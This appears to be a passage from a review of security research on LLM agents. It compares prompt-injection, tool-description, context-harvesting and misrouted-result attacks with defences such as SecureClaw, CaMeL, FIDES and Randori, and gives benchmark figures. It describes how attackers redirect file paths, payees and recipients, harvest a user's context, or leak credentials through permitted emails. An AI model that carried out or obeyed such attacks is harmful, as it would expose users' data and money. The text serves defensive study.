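The write path probably accounts for only part of the low attack success rate. About 198 attacks succeeded without a defence, but in the repeated run the policy engine refused only 43 proposals, some of which may have come from ordinary tasks. Most of the other attacks must have failed for another reason, probably because the model never proposed the attacker's action. SecureClaw also has a read path that gives the model short summaries instead of protected data, and these summaries leave out text inside certain suspicious tags. An attacker who avoided those tags might do better than AgentDojo's standard attack.

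In three of the four successful attacks, the agent used a permitted action on a principal that the attacker had chosen, meaning a person, account or organisation that the action concerns, such as the recipient of a message. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted kind of change in the office suite, but to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid don't name the underlying tasks, but all four must be among the 380 cases from the travel agency and the office suite, because no attack on the bank or the workplace chat succeeded in this run.

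The invoice with a false address for the approver would get through in the same way. The gateway records the attacker's address correctly, and the policy engine approves exactly this request if its rules check only the action type. The executor confirms that the request hasn't changed since it was approved and sends the invoice to the attacker. Ma and Schmid exclude such errors from their guarantee and attribute them to rules that are too coarse. A newer model might make fewer such requests, but the rule would still allow them.

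### Arguments that a tool's description changes

An attacker can influence a tool call's arguments before the agent reads any email. Many agents get tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The tool's provider supplies its name, a plain-language description and a list of its arguments, and the agent's software puts all of this into the system prompt. The provider's text is therefore among the trusted instructions, in documentation that the model has good reason to follow.

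Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, studied attackers who change a tool's description but not its code. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a project report, and the altered description leads the agent to replace the report's path with that of a private login key. The agent calls the tool the user needs, and the tool does what its code specifies, but it opens the wrong file. With a payment tool, the attacker could change the payee.

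Dai and colleagues took 109 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover 33 real MCP servers. They had a model refine each malicious description through trial and error, then tested it on three new requests per task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's value and none of five detectors flagged the description. Averaged over six models, attacks succeeded in 93.8% of cases on MCP Security Bench, 81.5% on MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% on MCPTox. The six models included GPT-5.6 Luna and several Qwen and Llama models, but no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

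For one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, Dai and colleagues also report how much each defence helped. The argument check in the table is a model that compares a tool call with the user's task and the tool's description. A second model cleans the tool's results. The last column shows the results when the detectors and the argument check are combined with two defences against ordinary prompt injection.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Does the user state the value? | No defence | Detectors | Argument check | All defences |
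|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 16 | No | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 18 | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| MCPTox | 75 | Yes | 88.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 50.7% |

Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rates on MCPTox to its requests, which state the correct value, such as the full path of the file to read. That can explain only a small part of the gap for Qwen, since the attacker's value still replaced the user's in 88% of cases without defences. The detectors made a larger difference by flagging more of the MCPTox descriptions. Stating the value would help a monitor much more than it helped the model, because software can compare the path in the call with the path in the request and refuse the call if they differ.

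The argument check performed poorly because it relied on the same tool description as the agent. It restored the user's file when a cruder attack ordered the agent to use the key's path, but left the key's path in place when the description presented it as the tool's normal behaviour. Training a model on examples of the attack worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%, but it also reduced how often the model chose the right tool in ordinary cases, from 93.3% to 78.0%.

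Dai and colleagues did not test a monitor with fixed rules, so these figures don't show how Progent or SecureClaw would have performed. Their performance would depend on how narrow their rules were. If the rules allowed the agent to read any file in the user's home folder, SecureClaw would approve the request for the login key and deliver exactly that file.

### Genuine results in the wrong task

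Agents can also get an argument wrong when nobody has written anything false. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a real tool result reaches the wrong task. In its example, one task checks the status of order 1837 and another is supposed to cancel order 2941. The software delivers the status of order 1837 to the second task, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead of order 2941.

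An attack or an ordinary software fault could give an approved request the wrong recipient or object. Agents that run for a long time store tool results in caches, queues and saved sessions, where the results can get mixed up. Zhi and colleagues cite a report from production use that LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents, mixed data between conversations. They also cite a security flaw in an MCP software kit that could send one client's correct response to another client.

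The ReplayBench benchmark has 19 scenarios, including email, payments and access rights. In the main test, a source task obtains a genuine approval for one object. The benchmark stores the approval and delivers it unchanged to a target task about another object. The agent then carries on as usual, and a separate program checks the saved data for a wrong change.

Zhi and colleagues ran eight models in three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, with ten trials for each of the 168 combinations. The average error rate was 64.9%, and in 64 combinations every trial ended in an error. Error rates varied little between frameworks but widely between models. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.9%, Qwen3.8-Max 21.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 96.7%.

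The instructions in these tests may have encouraged the errors. Zhi and colleagues print the user's request from one email case. It asks the agent to verify attachment B, but allows it to use an approved object already in the session if that check is still running. The benchmark delivers an approval for attachment A, so an agent that sends attachment A has done something its instructions allow. If the other cases use similar wording, the 64.9% is weak evidence of how often an agent would go wrong after a clear request. It is better evidence that models differ in how carefully they connect a result to the current task.

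For a comparison with prompt injection, Zhi and colleagues added an explicit malicious instruction to the stored result in the same email and file-sharing cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made no errors with the instruction but failed every time without it. GLM-5.3 also resisted the instruction in every trial, but failed in 60% and 80% of trials without it. These models had apparently learned to distrust commands in tool results, which doesn't help when a result contains none. A filter for malicious text would miss such a result too.

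### Binding recipient, object and phase

Ma and Schmid propose that rules should specify the right principal, object and task phase, as well as the action type. Whether a monitor can apply such rules depends on where the right values come from.

The easiest case is a request that contains the value itself, as in MCPTox. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes software that finds the source of each argument. It looks first for an exact match in the user's input or a list of trusted constants, then in the results of earlier tool calls. If the source is still unclear and the argument determines whom or what the action affects, the software treats the value as untrusted.

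An exact match proves that the user mentioned a value, but not what the user wanted done with it. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to take an invoice from ben@example.com and send it to carla@example.com. If an attacker gets the agent to send a confidential reply to Ben, his address still matches one the clerk gave. To block this, the rule has to specify that Carla is the recipient, so a person or a model must work out the role of each name before the agent reads anything untrusted.

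Often the request describes the right value without stating it. If the request says "the approver", the agent has to look up the email address in the staff directory. A rule can require that the address come from the directory, which would have stopped the fake address in the small print. But the attacker may be able to influence the lookup. If the invoice names the wrong manager and the agent looks up that name, the directory will return that manager's genuine address, which satisfies the rule.

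*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that traces each argument back to the user's request by recording which earlier calls supplied it, and which calls supplied the arguments of those calls. A monitor could use this record to detect that the name behind the address came from the invoice. It would still need a rule for what to do next, because the same chain of calls may be legitimate if the company lets suppliers name their contact on an invoice.

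Requests that ask the agent to choose are harder. A user who wants the two cheapest hotels has not named any hotel, so the agent has to work out the right values from search results. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a model works out the value of each argument separately, before it sees what the agent proposes. This keeps the agent's answer from influencing the model, but the model reads the same earlier results as the agent, including any text from an attacker. Ordinary software could check the agent's choice by sorting the hotels by price, but it could not check a request for a pleasant hotel near the conference. Even the price check would rely on prices supplied by the hotels, which could be false.

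The user may also leave a value, such as the recipient, entirely to someone else's text, for example by asking the agent to pay the bill in a file. A monitor that requires the recipient to come from the user's request must refuse such a task, much as NOMOS refused the genuine bill.

Better rules about principals would therefore have stopped SecureClaw's three wrong-principal attacks only if the right principal was in the user's request or in a source the attacker couldn't influence. AgentDojo's office suite has a contact list and a calendar that could be such sources for some tasks. In other tasks, especially those in the travel suite, the agent has to choose from listings that an attacker may have edited.

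Software can record what has already happened, so identifying the phase of a task depends less on the wording of the request. Zhi and colleagues found that this record is necessary even when the object is correct. They tested a simple defence that compares the object in a stored result with the object of the current task. It stopped every error in the file-sharing test where the two objects differed. But when an agent had already shared a report and received the old approval again, the objects matched, and the agent shared the report a second time in every trial.

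Three other defences prevented all the errors in Zhi and colleagues' tests, including those from duplicate, outdated and out-of-order results. The first shows the agent a result only if it belongs to the call the agent is waiting for. The second requires an unused ticket for every change. The third gives each object a counter that goes up whenever someone completes, cancels or revokes something, and rejects results with an old count. None of the three blocked a legitimate action, but the tests covered only GPT-5.5 in two scenarios.

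SecureClaw's executor has a similar protection, since it accepts each approval only once. That stops an attacker from using one approval to pay an invoice twice. The agent can still propose the same payment again and receive a new approval, unless the policy engine has a rule that each invoice may be paid only once and a record of which invoices the company has paid.

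## Authorised messages that carry private data

Rules that fix the recipient and the object of an action do not restrict what else a message contains. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to find a bug in a program and email a teammate about it. An attacker has planted a line in one of the program's logs that gets the agent to include environment variables in the email. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. The agent takes them from a file called .env, which it may have had good reason to open while looking for the bug, and sends the email to the teammate.

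Checks on the action type and the recipient both permit the email, because the user asked for one and the address is the teammate's. SecureClaw's approval of exact requests would only confirm that nobody changed the report after the policy engine approved it.

This email doesn't give the attacker the credentials unless the attacker is the teammate or can read the teammate's mail. But it leaves copies in two mailboxes and on a mail server, and the teammate may forward the report to a supplier or paste it into a public bug tracker.

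Scanning outgoing mail for text that looks like a key would catch a key copied in full but miss one that the agent had split up or encoded. Qu and colleagues instead want the software to mark the contents of .env as sensitive when the agent reads them, and to block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. They call this data flow integrity, one of four properties they require of a secure agent. The marks have to outlast the session, because an agent with long-term memory could otherwise read one user's budget in one session and mention it to another user in a later one.

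This is a form of information-flow tracking and, like other forms, it can block legitimate actions. Once the model has read .env, a cautious system would mark the whole report as sensitive and block the email the user asked for.

### What AgentLeak counts as a leak

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on more private data than a task requires. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each scenario has a vault of sensitive fields, such as a patient's diagnosis or social security number. The median vault has 29 fields, and the task needs only three of them, according to two experts in the relevant profession. To schedule an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

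Write *V* for the vault, *A* for the fields the task needs and *Cⱼ* for the content of channel *j*. A leak occurs if

sim(*v*, *Cⱼ*) > *τ* for some field *v* ∈ *V* ∖ *A* and some channel *j*

where sim measures how closely the content matches the field in meaning, and *τ* is a threshold of 0.72. A field may be permitted in one channel and forbidden in another. The benchmark distinguishes seven channels:

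| Channel | What passes through it | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The reply to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions and results | 68.8% |
| Tool inputs | Arguments sent to outside services | 62–86%, depending on the model |
| Tool outputs | Data that tools return | Not tested at scale |
| Shared memory | Notes that agents keep for later | 46.7% |
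| Logs | Records of what the agents did | Higher than for tool inputs |
| Files | Documents and stored records | Not tested at scale |

The figures for tool inputs and logs come from only 100 scenarios per model. The other three come from 4,979 runs in which a coordinating agent handed work to a second agent. In 41.7% of those runs, the final answer contained no forbidden field, but the agents had passed one to each other or stored one in memory, so checking only the answers would have missed it.

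Messages between agents leaked private data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models in these tests date from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

Attacks made almost no difference to how often messages between agents leaked private data. Leaks occurred in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.9%, but they count any leak in an attacked run as a success. Most of those leaks would probably have happened anyway, because agents tend to pass on everything they know about a task when they delegate part of it.

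El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish oversharing, where agents share more data than the task needs and may break data protection rules, from a breach, where an outsider obtains the data. Their benchmark measures oversharing, and most of these leaks are of that kind. Oversharing also makes a breach more likely, because an attacker who compromises one agent or obtains the logs will find more data there.

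### Action checks tested on AgentLeak

A monitor that checks actions has no control over most of these channels. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), for example, describes software designed to control only actions. The software rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two email calls with the same content count as the same request even if their fields come in a different order. It then checks the request against its rules and the current state of the system, and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person. The tool runs only with a signed approval for that request.

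Fatmi explicitly leaves out the question of whether an action matches what the user meant. In the debugging example, the request would include the email's body, but Faramesh would stop the email only if someone had written a rule that could recognise the credentials.

Ma and Schmid tested Faramesh and other defences on 496 attacked AgentLeak scenarios and on the 2,000 cases of Agent Security Bench, with GPT-4o mini as the model throughout.

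| System | Agent Security Bench: attack success | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed | AgentLeak: any leak | Final answer | Between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.65% | 0.85% | 93.95% | 33.47% | 92.74% | 51.61% |
| IPIGuard | 99.60% | 22.05% | 78.63% | 56.25% | 50.00% | 57.06% |
| DRIFT | 87.75% | 0.45% | 72.18% | 51.21% | 47.98% | 53.63% |
| Faramesh | 0.00% | 3.70% | 93.95% | 33.47% | 92.74% | 51.61% |
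| SecureClaw | 0.00% | 88.90% | 3.23% | 3.02% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

Faramesh stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench but let the agent complete only 3.7% of its tasks, so it may have stopped the attacks by blocking nearly everything the agent tried to do. Ma and Schmid supplied the rules it enforced, and its developer might have chosen better ones. SecureClaw let the agent complete far more tasks, partly because it gives a blocked agent a hint about what it may do instead, such as saving a draft. In a sample of 50 tasks, these hints raised the share completed from 70% to 86%.

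On AgentLeak, the agent leaked data in 93.95% of scenarios both with Faramesh and without a defence. The rates for each channel are also identical, which suggests that Faramesh didn't change the outcome of any scenario. By the time an agent proposes an action, the model has already read the data and may have sent it in a message to another agent, so refusing the action may be too late to prevent the leak.

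DRIFT and IPIGuard, which constrain the agent's plan, roughly halved the leaks between agents. But both leaked private data in the final answer more often than the undefended agent did, and DRIFT still had at least one leak in 72.18% of scenarios.

### Reference IDs in place of raw data

When a tool returns a protected value, SecureClaw's gateway stores it where the model can't reach it and gives the model a reference ID, an unpredictable string that stands for the value. For an invoice, the model receives an ID and a short summary with the vendor, the amount and the due date. The model can pass the ID to another agent, save it in memory or use it in a tool call. Only trusted software can exchange the ID for the invoice. The executor does this when it carries out an approved action.

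The ID is neither an encrypted copy nor a fingerprint of the invoice, so it contains nothing to decode. An attacker who controls the model could try to guess other valid IDs. If an ID is *κ* random bits long and *N* IDs are in use, *q* guesses succeed with a probability of at most

*qN* / 2^*κ*

Ma and Schmid require at least 128 bits. A million guesses against a million IDs would then succeed less than once in 10²⁶ attempts.

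A simpler remedy is to delete forbidden fields from messages and memory. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tried this in 120 scenarios, leaks in these two channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the deleted data. By contrast, an agent that uses reference IDs can still send a document to someone who needs it without reading it.

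The same ability can leak private data. Suppose the gateway had given the debugging agent an ID for the .env file. Through the injected line, the attacker could tell the agent to include that ID in the report, and the executor would replace it with the passwords when it sent the email. To prevent this, SecureClaw stores a list of permitted destinations with each ID. Somebody has to set the rule for each kind of data, such as allowing email for invoices but not for files of credentials. If the rule allows email in general, the teammate still receives the passwords, even though the model never has access to them.

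Ma and Schmid also removed parts of SecureClaw to find out which of them prevents leaks. They used 24 attacked cases for each version.

| Version | Leaks between agents | Leaks through shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without approval of exact requests | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without reference IDs | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Without either | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

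The leaks returned only when the reference IDs were missing. Without them, data also leaked in 4 of 24 cases that contained no attack. This fits the explanation for Faramesh's result, since checks on actions again failed to stop leaks in messages between agents. But with only 24 cases, zero leaks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and a difference of one or two cases in shared memory could easily be chance. The selected cases were also milder than the full test, in which messages between agents leaked in 92.74% of scenarios without a defence.

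In the full test, the complete system leaked private data in 16 of 496 scenarios, 15 times in the final answer and once in a message between agents. An agent has to give the user an answer, and reference IDs can't hide information that the summaries have already given the agent. Ma and Schmid don't establish what caused each of the 15 leaks, but they suggest releasing less through the summaries. Their test software also confirmed the release of final answers automatically, and a careful person might have stopped some of them.

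### Summaries as deliberate declassification

An agent that saw only IDs could do little, since it couldn't tell which of two invoices was due first or whether an email needed a reply. Each SecureClaw summary therefore deliberately declassifies some protected information, which the model can then repeat in any message or store in memory.

Fixed rules produce the summaries, without a language model. They keep at most eight items from any list or record and the first 512 characters of any text. They replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens, and remove certain suspicious tags. An attacker's instructions can't make these rules release more, but the rules also don't take the task into account.

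Ma and Schmid give a bound on how much the summaries can reveal. Suppose an attacker who controls the model tries to work out which of two possible sets of secrets it is dealing with. In read *i*, the secret is either *vᵢ* or *wᵢ*, and the model receives its summary, *D*(*vᵢ*) or *D*(*wᵢ*). Apart from the tiny chance of guessing an ID, the attacker's advantage is at most

min(1, Σᵢ Δ(*D*(*vᵢ*), *D*(*wᵢ*)))

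where Δ is the total variation distance, a measure of how different two outputs are. For fixed rules, it is 0 if the two summaries are identical and 1 if they differ at all. If every summary gives only a document's type and size, and these are the same for both secrets, the sum is zero. If summaries repeat the documents in full, one read is enough to tell them apart.

Ma and Schmid tested the actual rules on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. The summaries differed in 35 pairs (28.7%). They stayed the same whenever the change was to an ordinary email address, account number or web address, but differed whenever it was to a subject line, the first 512 characters of a text or the first eight items of a list. The 28.7% depends on which pairs the test included, so it isn't an estimate of how much a real agent would learn.

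Many .env files are shorter than 512 characters. If the gateway treated one as ordinary text, the summary could contain every password in it. A rule for such files could release the names of the settings and withhold their values, which would be enough to find a missing setting. Finding a wrong port number would require seeing some values, so the developer would have to decide which are safe to release. A rule that suits this task may release too much for the next one.

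### Fields that nobody marked

The gateway can protect a field only if it recognises the field as sensitive. Ma and Schmid tested this by making the gateway miss protected fields at random in AgentLeak's scenarios.

| Share of protected fields overlooked | Attacked scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 496 (3.63%) |
| 5% | 44 of 496 (8.87%) |
| 10% | 65 of 496 (13.10%) |
| 20% | 85 of 496 (17.14%) |

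These figures count only exact protected values in the final answer, messages between agents or shared memory. The 16 leaks in the main test were counted differently, so the two results can't be compared.

Small error rates matter because each task involves many fields. Ma and Schmid built a detector that judges fields by their names, types and the privacy instructions, without reading the values. It found 99.22% of the protected fields, but in 117 of 996 tasks it missed at least one. They developed it on the same tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

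Marking too many fields as protected does far less harm than marking too few. When the gateway wrongly marked up to 20% of harmless fields, no protected values leaked and the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks. A cautious version that worked only from the structure of the records also leaked nothing and completed 85.9%. A developer who is unsure about a field should therefore protect it, at least for tasks like these. Marking too many fields may do more harm in work where the model has to read long documents closely, such as reviewing a contract.

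### Tools that ask for the context

The gateway protects data that tools return but doesn't hide what users type, because the model needs the request to do the task. For example, a user who describes a medical problem and asks for a suitable clinic has put private data in the model's context.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that collect this context. The attacker publishes a tool on a public platform and waits for someone to install it. In the tool's description, the attacker claims that it needs the user's full request, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools to work properly. The agent chooses the tool and supplies this information as arguments, which code inside the tool can then send to the attacker.

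Unlike the wrong file paths in Dai and colleagues' attack, the arguments in ContextLeak accurately copy the user's words, so comparing them with the request would reveal nothing wrong.

Jia and colleagues trained a model to write these descriptions by trial and error on 800 simulated users, then tested them on different users. An agent based on Qwen3 8B chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's request, and copied the request almost word for word. It chose the tool in 89% of cases when the target was the conversation and 86% when it was the list of tools. GPT-5.1, which was not used in the training, chose it in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the target.

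The attack worked less well on a commercial product. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools available, chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, it sent the tool most of the conversation. All these tests begin after the user has installed the tool, so they don't measure how often an attacker would get a user to install it.

Four detectors that inspect tool descriptions missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones, probably because the descriptions contain no obvious commands. When the target was the user's request, two versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist injection chose the malicious tool in 8% and 10% of cases, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model chose the right tool only 18% of the time when there was no attack, so the result is weak evidence about models that people would use as agents.

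An allow-list that left out the tool would stop the attack. But if a model writes the list, it may choose tools by reading the same descriptions, and a tool described as necessary for every task has a good chance of being included. The monitor would then permit the call.

The remaining option is to check the arguments' contents. Jia and colleagues point out that legitimate tools often need context too. A translation service needs the text, and a clinic finder may need the symptoms. AgentLeak's results for tool inputs suggest that agents also give legitimate tools more information than the tools need, so a check that blocked every unnecessary detail would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. To block only the harmful cases, the monitor needs a reliable description of what each tool requires, and for a newly installed tool the only description may be the one the attacker wrote.

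## Plans fixed before untrusted data is read

Many of the attacks so far begin when the model that chooses an agent's actions reads something an attacker wrote. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed keeping such text away from that model. In his design, the dual-LLM pattern, a planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the emails, files and web pages. It has no tools and can only return answers, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden in an invoice.

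### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planner write its plan as a program. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes Python code for the whole task before any tool runs. For a request to pay a bill stored in a file, a simplified plan would have four steps:

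1. Read the file and store its text as *bill*.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the account number in *bill* and store the answer as *payee*.
3. Ask the quarantined model for the amount due and store the answer as *amount*.
4. Send *amount* to *payee*.

The planner writes these names but never sees the values, which an interpreter fills in when it runs the program. If an attacker adds a line to the bill telling the agent to change the user's password, the agent won't do it, because the program has no step that changes a password. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add steps. This property is called control-flow integrity.

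An attacker can still change the values that pass through the steps. If the bill contains a false account number, the quarantined model may return it, and step 4 will pay that account. CaMeL therefore also tracks information flow by labeling each value with its sources and permitted readers. A payment rule could refuse any recipient that came from an untrusted file. Researchers can switch these rules off to measure how much protection the fixed plan provides on its own.

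A fixed plan helps only while the attacker's text stays out of the planner's input. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and put the summary in its instructions to a notification agent. One database entry contained a command to email the data to an outside address. The plans of the coordinator and the database agent didn't change, but the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the command and added a step that emailed the data.

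On a benchmark of such multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The rate fell to 0.0% when Peters-Gill and colleagues also passed untrusted values to the next agent through a separate channel that the next agent's planner can't read. Few of the benchmark's attacks seem to exploit the handover between agents, so 0.2% probably understates the success rate of attacks that target it.

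### How FIDES hides data from its planner

A planner that writes the whole program in advance has to foresee everything the data might require. A request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague is easy to plan, since the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. A request to carry out today's to-do list is much harder, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call tasks like the to-do list data-dependent. They classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks.

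FIDES plans one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES gives the planner only the name of a variable that holds the data, similar to SecureClaw's reference IDs. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, FIDES marks everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

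The planner can also limit the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers. If there are *n* possible answers, an attacker who controls the text can convey at most

log₂ *n*

bits to the planner, or one bit for a yes or no. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a rule can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while refusing free text.

An attacker may need to change only one bit. In a worked example, a user asks FIDES to check the reviews and rating of a Paris hotel and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns "true", and the planner makes the reservation. Anyone who can manipulate the review page can get a room booked by turning a "false" into a "true". Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few AgentDojo tasks need them.

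They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that reads everything, with and without rules that check the labels. These are the shares of banking tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | GPT-4o, rules off | GPT-4o, rules on | o1, rules off | o1, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 98.8% | 37.5% | 96.2% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | 65.0% | 52.5% | 78.8% | 56.2% |

Hiding data from the planner makes tasks harder even before any rule blocks an action, because the planner has to work with values it can't read. The stronger model, o1, performed better under this constraint. Once the rules were enforced, FIDES did better than the ordinary agent, which couldn't make payments after reading an untrusted file.

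With the rules on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attack in any of AgentDojo's four settings. However, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack places text there, so their labels exactly matched the locations of the benchmark's attacks. A developer has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines from the planner because they were untrusted, but showed it the amounts and dates, which FIDES treated as trusted. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. An outsider who could cause a large charge on the account could trigger the same change without breaking any rule.

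### Practice runs in Randori

Code written by a model often fails on the first attempt, and the planner needs the error message to fix it. But if the program failed while handling an attacker's file, the message may contain the attacker's text. CaMeL censors such messages, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, solve the problem with practice runs. The planner in their agent, Randori, first tries its program on a mock bank account, where every file contains the same placeholder text and payments do nothing. The planner can read any error safely and try again. It then writes a final version, which runs on the real account. If that version fails, Randori can't repair it.

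Garby and colleagues built Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. LLMbda's interpreter labels every value and always tracks the labels, and the team has proved a theorem about what this tracking prevents. A program can create a quarantined model in a few lines of code by copying a conversation, clearing the copy, asking the model a question there and keeping only the answer.

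The protection also depends on the rules for each tool. In Randori's bank, an immediate payment needs a trusted recipient, but the amount may come from an untrusted file, so an attacker who controls a bill could inflate a payment to a genuine supplier. A scheduled payment needs a trusted amount, but the rule doesn't cover the recipient, so the same attacker could redirect a payment whose amount the user had stated. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they made the rules less strict than CaMeL's to keep their prototype simple.

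### Attacks on AgentDojo's bank

AgentDojo's banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the user's task gives the attacker enough to carry out the attack.

In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in the plan. For example, the user wants a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a payment. A fixed plan should stop these attacks without any labels.

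In the other 47 pairs, the plan could contain every step the attack needs. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the attacker only has to change the recipient. These pairs make up about a third of the banking suite. The equivalent figure for the tool filter across all of AgentDojo was 17%.

Garby and colleagues ran every task and every pair three times with each model. They also re-ran CaMeL with two of the models. Many of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, and the table includes only those that did.

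| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks, 97 pairs | Successful attacks, 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
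| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

Only two attacks succeeded in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL resisted every attack with its rules on, but the rules cut its utility by almost half. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes programs in a typed language and the compiler helps enforce the rules. This system had a similar loss in AgentDojo's workplace chat, where Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 tasks without its rules and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

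CaMeL's rules had few attacks to stop. With the rules off, only 5 of 622 completed runs ended in a successful attack, including 3 of the 282 runs on the 47 pairs where the plan itself offers no protection. This is probably partly because AgentDojo's attacks are written as instructions to an agent, and a quarantined model that has to return an account number has no tools to carry them out. A convincing bill with a false account number would test the rules better.

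Two of the five successes should have been impossible, because they were among the 97 pairs whose plans lack the tool the attacker needs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and the contents determined which branch ran. The attacker's instructions only had to select a branch. Such a plan is fixed in advance but permits almost any action, like an allow-list that includes a shell.

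Randori's higher utility isn't all due to a better design. With MiMo, it completed 13 more runs than CaMeL with its rules on. Without endorsement, the feature that lets a program treat chosen untrusted data as trusted, Randori completed 26 runs, still 8 more than CaMeL. Endorsement can't explain those 8 runs, but Randori's looser rules may well. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 16 different tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are 75% ± 19 points for Randori with GPT-5.2 and 37.5% ± 27 points for CaMeL with its rules on.

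### Payments dictated by a file

Both attacks that succeeded against Randori were runs of the same user task and attack with GPT-5.2. The user tells the agent to read a text file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker has replaced the file's contents with their own payment request, and the agent pays it.

Randori's payment tool requires a trusted recipient, and an account number from a file is untrusted. To do what the user asked, the planner had to include an endorsement in the plan. In LLMbda this is a visible line of code, so an auditor can find it. Write a value's label as (*i*, *s*), where *i* is its level of trust and *s* its secrecy. If a program endorses the value to a new trust level *i*′, its label becomes

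(*i*′ ⊔ *pᵢ*, *s* ⊔ *pₛ*)

where (*pᵢ*, *pₛ*) is the label of the data that led the program to run this line, and ⊔ takes the less trusted or more secret of two levels.

Endorsement doesn't change the value's secrecy *s*, so a program can't use it to release a secret. If untrusted data led the program to this line, *pᵢ* is untrusted and the value stays untrusted. An attacker whose text ends up in generated code therefore can't normally endorse their own data. But in the file payment, the planner wrote the endorsement from the user's request alone, before any untrusted data came in, so it took full effect.

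Garby and colleagues consider two ways to restrict endorsement. The first would let a program endorse only values from a fixed list, which works when an agent sorts emails into a few categories but not for account numbers. In the second, the software could mark endorsed values and refuse to endorse anything computed from them. This prevents a chain in which one careless endorsement lets an attacker's code make more. The bank agent endorses an account number only once, so the second restriction would permit both the legitimate payment and the attack.

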